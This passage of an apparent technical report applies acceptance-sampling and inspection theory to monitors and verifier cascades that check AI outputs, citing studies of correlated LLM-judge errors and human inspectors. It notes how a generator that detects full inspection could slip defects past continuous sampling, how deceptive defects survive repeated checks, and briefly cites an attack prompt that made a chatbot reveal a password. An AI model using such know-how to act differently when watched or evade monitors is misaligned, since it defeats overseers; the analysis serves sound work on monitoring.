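| Strict (15%, 7%) | 0.17% | $229 | $167 | $163 |
| Better (1%, 12%) | 0.023% | $140 | $32 | $26 |

The strict setting is the cheapest of the first three monitors at a 1% defect rate, but at 0.1% it costs more than having no monitor. If the defect rate falls below the break-even point, a developer may therefore be able to keep the monitor by making it more lenient.

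*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* modelled production lines with several stages. Under some conditions, constant error rates significantly changed how many inspection stations a line should have, where they should go and what each good unit cost. Random variation in an inspector's performance mattered little. Likewise, in the formula above, a monitor whose catch rate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1 has the same expected cost as one fixed at 0.8. But such variation does weaken a claim based on a sample with no defects, as the previous section showed.

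The hardest input to estimate is k2. According to Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, the largest part of it is damage to the company's reputation, which is difficult to put into figures. A rough estimate may be enough if the defect rate is far from break-even. With 1% defects, the monitor in the running example pays for itself as long as an escaped defect costs more than about 74 cents. But k2 is an average, so a monitor that catches 80% of defects may prevent much less than 80% of the harm if it misses the expensive ones.

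Deming suggests running a cheap test and a trusted "master" test on the same 200 items and pricing each disagreement to find out whether the cheap test saves money. Suppose the trusted check makes no mistakes and costs $0.05 per output. Checking 200 outputs costs $10 with the trusted check and $0.20 with the monitor, but the monitor's errors add an average of about $4 for missed defects and $1 for false alarms, so the monitor saves about $4.80 on average. However, a trial this small would contain no misses about two-thirds of the time, making the monitor look better than it is, and a single miss would make it look more expensive than the trusted check. Deming advises testing another 200 or 400 items if the result is in doubt, and keeping the master test if the doubt remains.

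### When sampling pays

Sampling becomes useful when the defect rate varies and the developer doesn't know today's rate. Suppose a generator produces 0.1% defective outputs on nine days out of ten and 3% on the other, with nothing to indicate which kind of day it is. The developer can use the $0.05 check, whose break-even rate is 0.5%, and can hold each day's 10,000 outputs until it has the sample's results.

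| Policy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | $390 |
| Check everything | $500 |
| Check 200, and the rest if 3 or more are defective | $162 |
| Check 200, and the rest if any are defective | $212 |
| Know each day's defect rate in advance | $140 |

The sample costs $10 and saves more than $200 a day compared with the better of the two all-or-none policies. But running the cheap monitor on every output would cost an average of $138 a day, including its misses and false alarms. That is slightly less than the expensive check would cost even if the developer knew each day's rate in advance. Sampling is mainly a way to limit spending on an expensive check, so there is little need for it when the monitor costs a tenth of a cent.

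*Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, a report from the University of Copenhagen, analyses the general case. If lots come from two processes, sampling can be the cheapest policy only when the break-even rate lies between their defect rates. If both are below it, the developer should accept every lot without inspection. But the report notes that without inspection there is no running check on the assumptions that justified this policy, so it treats sampling partly as insurance against declining quality.

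The report also finds that the usual 10% consumer's risk (the chance of accepting a bad lot) is too high for large lots, because the same risk costs more as the lot grows. It recommends plans that give a lot whose quality is between good and bad a 50% chance of acceptance. Under these plans, the risks of accepting a bad lot and rejecting a good one both shrink as lots get larger, while the sample grows only with the logarithm of the lot size.

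If the defect rate swings unpredictably across the break-even point, the developer may not know the two rates or how often each occurs. Deming calls this case chaos and recommends rules from a 1982 dissertation by Joyce Orsini. Under these rules, the developer inspects everything if k2 is at least 1,000 times k1 and nothing if it is less than 10 times k1. In between, the developer checks 200 items and accepts the rest only if none is defective. The developer should therefore run the cheap monitor on everything, since its ratio is 10,000, and should sample with the $0.05 check, whose ratio is 200. Orsini's sampling rule, shown in the fourth row of the table above, costs $50 a day more than the plan in the third row, but the developer can use it without knowing how often bad days occur.

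These savings depend on being able to hold or recall the lot. If an agent's actions take effect immediately, inspecting a sample that evening can't stop that day's defects, though it may still help the developer prevent later ones.

When defects are very rare, sampling removes hardly any of them. Baudin considers a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had 3 defects in its last million. The next lot has a 99.6% chance of containing none. Raising that to 99.7% takes a sample of 260 parts, and 99.9% takes 760. But with such a good record, a single defect is strong evidence that something has changed. Baudin advises reporting it to the supplier and inspecting everything until the problem is solved.

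Repairing a fault found through sampling can save far more than catching the defects in the sample. If a $10 sample reveals a fault in the generator, and fixing it cuts the defect rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer with no monitor saves $500 on every 10,000 later outputs. A developer already using the monitor in the running example saves about $100.

Deming's "no inspection" rule still involves some checking. He advises looking at incoming material regularly, perhaps skipping some lots, and comparing the results with the supplier's own tests. The rule applies only while the defect rate is known to be safely below break-even, so someone has to keep checking the rate.

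### Continuous sampling and skip-lot plans

Outputs often arrive as a stream rather than in lots. Western Electric's quality handbook explains that continuous sampling plans count the good units between defects instead of the defects in a lot. Harold Dodge devised the first such plan, CSP-1, in 1943. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every unit until i in a row are good, then checks only a fraction g of the units after that. As soon as a sampled unit is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every one.

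With a constant defect rate, the share of outputs that the plan inspects in the long run is

F = g / (g + (1 − g)(1 − p′)^i)

where p′ is the apparent defect rate, so inspector error affects how often the plan switches. If good outputs replace flagged ones, the outgoing defect rate is p(1 − sF). The table below applies these formulas to a plan that requires 100 good outputs in a row and then samples 10%.

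| Inspector | Share inspected, no defects | Share inspected, 1% defects | Outgoing rate, 1% defects | Share inspected, 5% defects | Outgoing rate, 5% defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 23% | 0.77% | 95% | 0.25% |
| Monitor, counting every flag | 95% | 98% | 0.22% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Monitor, counting only true flags | 10% | 20% | 0.84% | 87% | 1.5% |

If every flag counts as a defect, false alarms keep the plan in full inspection almost permanently, because the monitor rarely passes 100 outputs in a row even when all of them are good. Rechecking the flags lets the plan switch between full inspection and sampling again, but it then inspects too few outputs because the monitor misses some defects. With a perfect inspector, the outgoing defect rate under this plan never exceeds about 1.1%, whatever the incoming rate. With the monitor and rechecked flags, it rises to about 1.7%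 at around 3% incoming defects, dips to 1.5% at 6%, then reaches 2% at 10%.

That 1.1% cap depends on the process being in statistical control, meaning that each unit has the same independent chance of being defective. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit without this condition, but a different one. Suppose a process produced only good units during full inspection and only defects during sampling. Each cycle would have 100 good units, then an average of 10 defects, the last of which would be caught by sampling. Nine defects would escape in every 110 units, an outgoing rate of 8.2% even with a perfect inspector. An ordinary machine is unlikely to behave like this, but a generator that could detect full inspection might. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, derived limits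 for several modified plans that respond differently when sampling finds a defect.

While the plan samples 10% of outputs, an average of nine defects pass before a perfect inspector finds one, however high the defect rate. With the monitor in the running example, the average is 11.5. Returning to full inspection also doesn't necessarily alert anyone who could repair the process. In *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes*, Hryniewicz argues that continuous plans should have automatic alarms for deteriorating quality.

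SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* notes that the same switching procedure works for batches, or lots. According to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990), Dodge introduced this version in 1955 to reduce inspection of lots from a source with a good record. Suppose a developer normally checks 200 outputs from each lot and accepts the lot if at most 2 are defective. After four acceptances in a row, they check only a random quarter of lots until one fails.

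With 1% defects, a perfect inspector would sample 61% of lots under this plan. The monitor, with its flags rechecked, would sample 47%, because its misses let more lots pass, which leads to more skipping. If every flag counted as a defect without a recheck, almost no lots would pass and skipping would almost never begin. If the defect rate jumped to 3% while the developer was skipping lots, the first rejection would come after an average of 4.3 lots with a perfect inspector and 4.6 with the monitor. Nearly all of that delay comes from the skipping rather than from the monitor's errors.

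### Ten dollars spent two ways

A developer with $10 to inspect 10,000 outputs, 100 of them defective, could run the cheap monitor on every output and catch 80 defects, or run the $0.05 check on a random 200 and find about two. If each escaped defect costs $10, the monitor prevents $800 of harm and the sample prevents about $20.

This comparison leaves out the cost of handling the monitor's 575 flags. Rechecking them all with the $0.05 check would cost another $28.75. If the $10 budget also has to cover rechecking, it is enough to screen about 2,580 outputs and catch about 21 defects, still ten times as many as the sample finds. If the developer instead withholds every flagged output without rechecking, the 495 false alarms cost $49.50 at ten cents each.

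The cost of human review can change the result. After the monitor's $10 cost, rechecking every flag is worthwhile only if each recheck costs less than about $1.37. If 0.1% of outputs are defective, the monitor raises nearly as many flags but catches only 8 defects, so the limit falls to about 14 cents. A cascade, which puts an intermediate check between the monitor and the reviewer, can lower the total cost.

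Unlike the monitor, the sample measures the defect rate directly, though 200 outputs give only a rough estimate. If two are defective, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The monitor's 575 flags don't give even a rough estimate unless the developer knows the monitor's false-alarm rate very precisely. The sample can also reveal kinds of defect that the monitor always misses, which makes it useful for auditing the monitor.

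Repeating the sample each day gives a better estimate and shows whether the rate is drifting. Deming recommends combining samples until each point on a chart covers three or four defects on average. With 200 checks a day, that takes about two days at a defect rate of 1%, but 15 to 20 days at 0.1%. At the lower rate, a developer would be slow to notice a modest increase.

### Deming's objection to relying on inspection

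Deming saw choosing the cheapest inspection policy as only a stopgap. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) argues that acceptance sampling can't put quality into a product, and that inspection followed by rework is always costly and unsatisfactory. In his experience, most defects came from the system of production, including its design, materials and training, which only management could change. He put the share at 85%, but only to show that such faults outweighed those of particular workers or machines. He also objected to setting an acceptable outgoing defect rate. He later wrote that a buyer who accepts 3% defective is telling the supplier that they want 3 bad items in every 100.

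The objection is strongest for products with many parts. Deming describes a car boot with 70 welded seams. If one weld in 2,100 fails, about one boot in 30 leaks. An AI agent's long task has the same structure. If each of 70 actions independently had a 1% chance of being defective, about half of all tasks would contain a defect. A monitor that caught 80% of defective actions would still miss a defect in 13% of tasks, and it would raise three or four false alarms per task.

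When a monitor is already running, halving the defect rate prevents as many escaped defects as halving the monitor's miss rate, because the number that escape is proportional to the defect rate p times the miss rate m. But reducing the defect rate also leaves fewer flagged defects to deal with, and if the rate falls far enough, the developer can switch the monitor off. Deming wanted this outcome, provided that the process had really improved. He mentions a company that reduced its recorded defects by eliminating eight out of ten inspectors. Defective products were later returned with claims attached.

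However, a repair can take a long time, and defects keep arriving in the meantime. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology in manufacturing, tested Deming's criterion on several factory cases and found that full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. The goal was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several cases this hadn't happened after a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Papadakis also stresses that the criterion assumes manufacturers monitor the process continuously with control charts, which plot quality over time to reveal changes, and keep batches made while the process was out of control from reaching the inspector. Without that assurance, a low average defect rate isn't enough to justify stopping inspection.

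Deming recognized that some buyers can't get a supplier to fix its process. If a material is a by-product that makes up less than 1% of the supplier's business, the supplier has little reason to improve it. He advised such buyers to treat the material like iron ore and refine it themselves. A developer who builds on another company's model is in a similar position. They can change their instructions and restrict what the model may do, but they can't retrain it at will.

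## Theory of several checks: cascades, repetition and shared errors

The $0.05 check in the last section was too expensive to run on every output, but a cascade runs it only on the outputs that the cheap monitor flags. In the simplest cascade, the developer acts on an output only if both checks flag it.

### A two-stage cascade

Let s1 and f1 be the cheap check's catch and false-alarm rates, and let s2 and f2 be the expensive check's rates on the outputs that reach it. The checks cost c1 and c2 per output. Since both have to flag an output, the rates multiply:

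catch rate = s1 × s2

false-alarm rate = f1 × f2

cost per output = c1 + c2 × (p × s1 + (1 − p) × f1)

The last bracket is the share of outputs that the cheap check escalates, which is its apparent defect rate.

Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit, catches 90% of defects and flags 5% of good outputs. The expensive check costs 50 units and, among the outputs that reach it, catches 95% of defects and flags 2% of good outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are defective, the cheap check escalates 90 defects and 495 good outputs. The expensive check then flags an average of 85.5 of those defects and about 10 of the good outputs. Only 5.85% of outputs reach the expensive check, so the average cost is 1 + 50 × 0.0585, or about 3.9 units per output, compared with 50 if it inspected everything. This example assumes that the two checks err independently.

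| Arrangement | Cost per output | Defects caught, of 100 | Good outputs flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Expensive check alone | 50 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Cascade (both must flag) | 3.9 | 85.5 | 10 | 90% |
| Either check may flag | 48 | 99.5 | 683 | 13% |

The cascade catches fewer defects than either check would alone. It misses 14.5 defects because 10 pass the cheap check and never reach the expensive one, which wrongly clears another 4.5. Even a perfect expensive check would raise the number caught only to 90, because the developer releases whatever the cheap check passes.

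To catch more defects, the developer has to improve the cheap check or make it stricter. In the bell-curve model from the first section, making the check strict enough to catch 97% of defects raises its false-alarm rate to about 15%. The cascade then catches 92 defects instead of 85.5, but it costs 8.8 units per output because the expensive check has to review many more good outputs.

The expensive check is meant to clear false alarms, so whether it is worth paying for depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose, as in the last section, that a unit costs $0.001 and an escaped defect costs $10. For every 10,000 outputs, adding the expensive check to the cheap one then costs $29.25 to run and $45 in defects that it wrongly clears. It removes 485 false alarms, so it pays for itself only if each one costs more than about 15 cents. If each false alarm takes a dollar of someone's time to resolve,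 the cascade cuts the total cost from $605 to $194.

### Flagging when either check objects

To recover the cheap check's misses, the expensive check has to read the outputs that the cheap one passed. If the developer withholds an output when either check objects, a defect escapes only if both miss it:

catch rate = 1 − m1 × m2

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2)

This is the unanimity rule from the fashion-house example, applied to two inspectors. In the table it catches 99.5 defects but costs nearly as much as running the expensive check on everything. Running the expensive check on the 9,415 passed outputs finds 9.5 more defects at about 49,600 units each, compared with about 340 units per confirmed defect among the cascade's escalated outputs. At $0.001 a unit, each extra defect costs nearly $50 to find, which would be worthwhile only if a defect did much more than the $10 of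 harm assumed so far.

Shared errors affect the two rules differently. In the extreme case, the expensive check misses only defects that the cheap one also misses, and wrongly flags only good outputs that the cheap one also flags. The cascade then catches 90 defects instead of 85.5, because the expensive check confirms every defect it receives, but the cascade's false alarms rise from 10 to 198. Under the either-check rule, the number of defects caught falls from 99.5 to 95, the same as with the expensive check alone. A developer who wrongly assumes the checks' errors are independent will therefore overestimate how many false alarms a cascade clears, or how many defects the either-check rule catches. The overestimate of defects caught can be large even when the dependence is moderate. If the checks' misses have a correlation of 0.3 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the share of defects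 that both miss rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

Some cascades escalate the outputs the cheap check is unsure about, whichever way it leans. The expensive check can then recover misses that the cheap check was unsure about. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, simulated such cascades using recorded verdicts on 5,003 pairings of a piece of work with a grading criterion. Their cheap checks were two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The expensive checks were language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much.

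The cascades saved a lot of money but added little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, none beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may come from the labels. On most of the graded scales, the judges scored work lower than the human raters did, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated rating conventions could explain the gap.

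### Repetition and the Odds Law

If each check misses a share m of the defects and the checks are independent, k checks together miss a share m^k, so misses fall exponentially with the number of checks. Two independent inspections that each miss 10% of defects will together miss 1%. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* describes it as a widespread misconception that repeating an inspection also cuts misses from 10% to 1%, because looking at one thing twice is hardly the same as looking at two independent things.

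Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, expresses the independent case in terms of odds. Suppose the developer releases an output only if every check passes it. Each check then multiplies the odds that a surviving output is good by

(1 − f) / m

which is the rate at which the check passes good outputs divided by the rate at which it passes defects. For the monitor in the running example, with its 5% false-alarm rate and 20% miss rate, this ratio is 4.75. With 1% defects, the odds start at 99 to 1 and rise to 470 to 1 after one check, 2,234 to 1 after two and about 10,600 to 1 after three. The outgoing defect rate after three checks would be about 0.009%, although the checks would also have withheld 14% of the good outputs.

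In Aksu's example, a generator is right 55% of the time, and a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Among answers that pass five independent checks, 99.92% are right. Aksu calculates that a majority vote among the generator's own answers would need about 1,400 answers to reach 99.9%, while the checks take a few dozen calls, including those needed to replace rejected answers. The number of checks needed grows only logarithmically as the target failure rate falls, provided the check passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Repeating a check that passes both equally often does not raise the share of right answers.

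Aksu also proves that the law has a limit. When every check uses the same evidence, no combination of their verdicts can be more reliable than the best possible decision from that evidence. Further checks help only if they contribute new information.

### Deceptive defects survive

Aksu left open what happens when checks are partly correlated. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each defect its own probability of passing a check. Suppose three-quarters of defects are obvious and pass the running example's monitor 5% of the time, while the other quarter are deceptive and pass 65% of the time. The average miss rate is still 20%, so a test with one verdict per defect couldn't distinguish this monitor from one that has a 20% chance of missing each defect.

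| Checks | Obvious defects left, of 75 | Deceptive defects left, of 25 | Total left | Total left if every defect had a 20% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 16.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | almost none | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.03 |

The first check removes nearly all the obvious defects, so 81% of the defects left are deceptive. The monitor misses 20% of the defects on its first check, 54% of the remaining ones on its second, and 64% of those still left on its third.

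If a is a defect's chance of passing one check, the share of defects left after k checks is the average of a^k over all defects. If the checks were independent, the share would be (average of a)^k. The two are equal for one check, but with more checks the actual share is larger unless every defect has the same chance of passing. A developer can therefore measure a monitor's catch rate perfectly and still badly overestimate how many defects several checks will catch.

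If defects' chances of passing a check range all the way up to 1, some of those remaining after any number of checks are harder to catch than most of the earlier ones. Han proves that failures then fall roughly in proportion to 1/k^b, where k is the number of checks and b is larger if nearly undetectable defects are rarer. With b = 1, halving the failure rate requires doubling the number of checks. If the checks were independent, each added check would cut the remaining failures by the same factor.

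In Han's main worked example, half of the answers are wrong at the start. A single check catches 70% of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The failure rate is the share of surviving answers that are wrong. The last column, calculated from the same model, gives the share of the remaining wrong answers that the latest check catches.

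| Checks | Failure rate, assuming independence | Failure rate, with correlation | Caught by the latest check, with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 70% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 14% |

After five checks the real failure rate is 20 times the predicted rate, and after ten it is about 3,000 times the predicted rate. Correlation also changes the best number of checks. If a wrong answer costs 1,000 times as much as a check, and every answer goes through every check, the best number is 6 under independence and 15 in Han's correlated example. The failure rate with those 15 checks is still about 1%, compared with 0.07% for the 6 independent ones.

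If a share w of the defects pass every check, no number of checks can improve the odds of a good output by more than a factor of 1/w. In the running example, if 5 of the 100 defects always pass, the outgoing defect rate can't fall below about 0.05%. The monitor described earlier that never catches one of five kinds of defect is a severe case, because repeating its check brings no further improvement.

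Blind spots are hard to measure. Two verdicts on each of many known defects are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding a blind spot can take many more. In one of Han's simulations, one monitor always passed a tenth of the defects and another passed that same tenth 97% of the time. The two were nearly indistinguishable after five verdicts per defect, and it took 50 to tell them apart. Han adds that the defects should be the generator's own mistakes, since a monitor may do well on artificial errors and badly on the ones this generator tends to make.

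All of Han's tests used synthetic data drawn from models of this kind, so they show that the estimates work if the theory is right, but not how closely real monitors follow it. An older experiment with real outputs gives the theory limited support. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) attacked a customer-service chatbot with a prompt that often made it reveal a password. Six copies of a similar model checked each reply, and the system rejected any reply that at least four flagged. They had first collected 50 replies, 11 of them bad, and run 50 checks on each.

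Assuming that every bad reply had the same chance of passing led to a prediction that 2.2% of accepted replies would be bad, while using each reply's own measured chance led to a prediction of 4.2%. The actual figure was 3.2% (32 in 1,000), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 4.5%, so the test can't firmly rule out either prediction. Watts and Sokol also estimated that more checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. That extrapolation isn't safe with a sample of 11 bad replies, because if one bad reply in 50 always passed, the sample would probably not include one.

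### When more checks do harm

The theory so far leaves out false alarms, but good outputs can also differ in how easily they pass. A correct program written in an unusual style might fail check after check. Among the outputs that passed the earlier checks, another check raises the share that are good only if good outputs are more likely to pass it than defective ones.

Han gives an example in which this condition eventually fails. One check passes 67% of right answers on average and 30% of wrong ones, so repetition should be very effective under the Odds Law. But fewer right answers than wrong ones pass nearly every time. If half the answers are right at the start, the share of right answers among those that pass every check is 69% after one check and peaks at 79% after five. It then falls to 75% after ten and 62% after twenty, whereas the Odds Law predicts nearly 100%. Only about 1% of the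 right answers pass all twenty checks.

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate discards far fewer good outputs, but repeated checks can also eventually raise the defect rate among the outputs that pass. If each check flags every good output with probability 5% and always passes certain defects, those defects eventually make up nearly all that remain. Each further check then removes 5% of the good outputs and almost none of the defects, so the defect rate rises.

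A majority vote avoids some of this, because one mistaken objection no longer rejects a good output. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. When judges share errors, a vote makes whatever verdict most of them would reach on a particular output more likely. A majority of nine judges passes a certain defect 98% of the time if each judge has an 80% chance of passing it, and about 10% of the time if each has a 30% chance.

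Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact condition under which voting lowers precision, which there means the share of accepted answers that are right. Let F1 and T1 be the shares of wrong and right answers that one judge accepts, and let Fk and Tk be the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. For a given task, the vote lowers precision when

Fk / F1 > Tk / T1

or in words, when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Suppose half of the defects pass each judge 80% of the time and the other half pass 10% of the time, while every good output passes 95% of the time. One judge passes 45% of the defects. A majority of nine passes 49% of the defects and practically all the good outputs, so the factors are 1.09 and 1.05 and the condition holds. With 1% defects, the outgoing defect rate rises from 0.48% to 0.49%.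 A developer might accept that in return for having almost no false alarms, but the eight extra judges haven't made the released outputs any safer.

Iyengar tested the condition on recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. It lowered precision on 61% of the problems, although average precision barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised precision on 86% of the questions, and average precision rose from 57% to 64%. With the same judges and voting rule, extra calls helped on GPQA but not on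 MATH-500, so choosing the number of calls requires labelled examples from the task itself.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators served as the ground truth. Kohli then calculated the effective number of votes,

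n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. The best single judge was roughly as accurate as the panel on this dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points more accurate on three others, though a developer would need labelled data to identify it.

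Disagreement among annotators can't fully explain the shared errors. People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected. But the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two responses and the answers are more definite. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation.

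More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proposes methods that explicitly model the dependence between judges, and warns that ignoring it can produce confident wrong answers. Such methods can keep a developer from trusting a unanimous vote too much, but they can't supply evidence that all the judges lacked.

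The effective number of votes describes how much the panel's average error varies, but it doesn't directly predict how often a majority is wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. The paper's panel of ten judges had an effective number of votes of about 3.5. Counting all ten judges' votes as separate observations also made differences between two systems look more certain than they were. In up to 28% of comparisons, this method gave a significant difference where a test that counted each item once did not.

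The same formula applies when a single monitor reads related outputs. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured an automatic verifier's errors on groups of eight answers to the same prompt, a grouping that some training methods use. The errors had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts gave as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent verdicts would. The correlation was near zero for answers that differed only in simple formatting and reached 0.69 for some answers that needed structural or semantic parsing.

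### Different models, tools and evidence

Han concludes that once checks are strongly correlated, a developer should stop adding similar checks and look for one that misses different defects. In the earlier example of obvious and deceptive defects, a second reading by the same monitor leaves 10.8 of 100 defects undetected. An independent monitor with the same 20% miss rate would leave 4, and even one that missed half of all defects would leave 10. A less accurate monitor can therefore be the better second check if its errors are independent.

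Using a second monitor from a different company doesn't ensure that the two make independent errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a comparison of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and providers differed.

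Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of response pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weak judges can lower a panel's accuracy even when their errors are independent, because they make so many. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, however, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%.

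Other evidence suggests that strong models do differ in useful ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of long research and coding tasks. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on the research tasks and 21% on the coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. But low overlap doesn't prove independence. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent judges who were each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by only 11%.

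*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested second reviews directly on 150 errors planted across 30 items, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. A lightweight model from another company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The result also depends on records of the same-model reviews that Song could not fully verify.

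In a fact-checking experiment, changing the model family made no clear difference. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested several arrangements of models on 300 claims, giving each the same prepared evidence. One small model judged 186 claims correctly. A vote of five readings by that model, with the passages in a different order each time, got 196 right. In another arrangement, two models proposed findings and a third audited them. Using an auditor from another family made the verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of the original judge. This fits Aksu's limit on checks that share their evidence, since all the arrangements read the same passages.

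New evidence can come from running a program, looking up a source or measuring the result of an action. A test that runs the code can expose a fault that every model reading the same text overlooked. But tests also miss faults, and the share they miss can rise as the generator improves. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Iyengar measured how many of each model's wrong programs passed the original tests but failed a more thorough set. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. The tests were the same for every model, so their miss rate depended on which generator had written the code, and it isn't safe to apply a figure measured on one generator to its successor.

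## Experiments with human inspectors

To measure an inspector's accuracy, an experimenter needs items whose true condition is known. Experimenters usually mix known defects with good items, have the inspector judge each one, and count the misses and false alarms. Some do this in a separate session, while others slip the test items into ordinary work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports do the latter, with X-ray systems that project fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags.

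The 20% to 30% error rate quoted earlier for complex inspection comes from Drury and Fox (1975). See and colleagues contrast it with a minimum of about one error in 1,000, from Swain and Guttmann (1983), which applies mainly to very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms, so the 20% to 30% figure is probably closer to the share of defects missed than to the share of all verdicts that are wrong.

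When defects are rare, an inspector can miss many of them and still have a low overall error rate. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) cites an early study in which experienced radiologists missed 30% of abnormal chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 2% of normal ones. Later analyses found errors in only 3.5% to 4% of all imaging studies, but most images are normal, so that rate is a poor measure of how often radiologists miss abnormalities.

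### The Sandia experiment

*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes how Sandia National Laboratories tested 82 inspectors from American nuclear weapons sites on small foil tabs used in safety-critical components. The inspectors first trained until they reached 90% accuracy. Each then judged 100 tabs, spending about a minute on each, and rated their confidence in every verdict. They looked for eight kinds of defect, such as tears, creases and fingerprints. In a second round, each inspector judged 40 tabs that a previous inspector had judged with low or medium confidence.

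In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), inspectors caught 85% of the defective parts but also rejected 35% of the good ones. The catch rate was only slightly above the industry average of 80%, and the false-alarm rate was unusually high. In the bell-curve model from the first section, these rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for the monitor in the running example. The model predicts that if the inspectors had been lenient enough to reject only 5% of the good parts, they would have caught about 41% of the defective ones.

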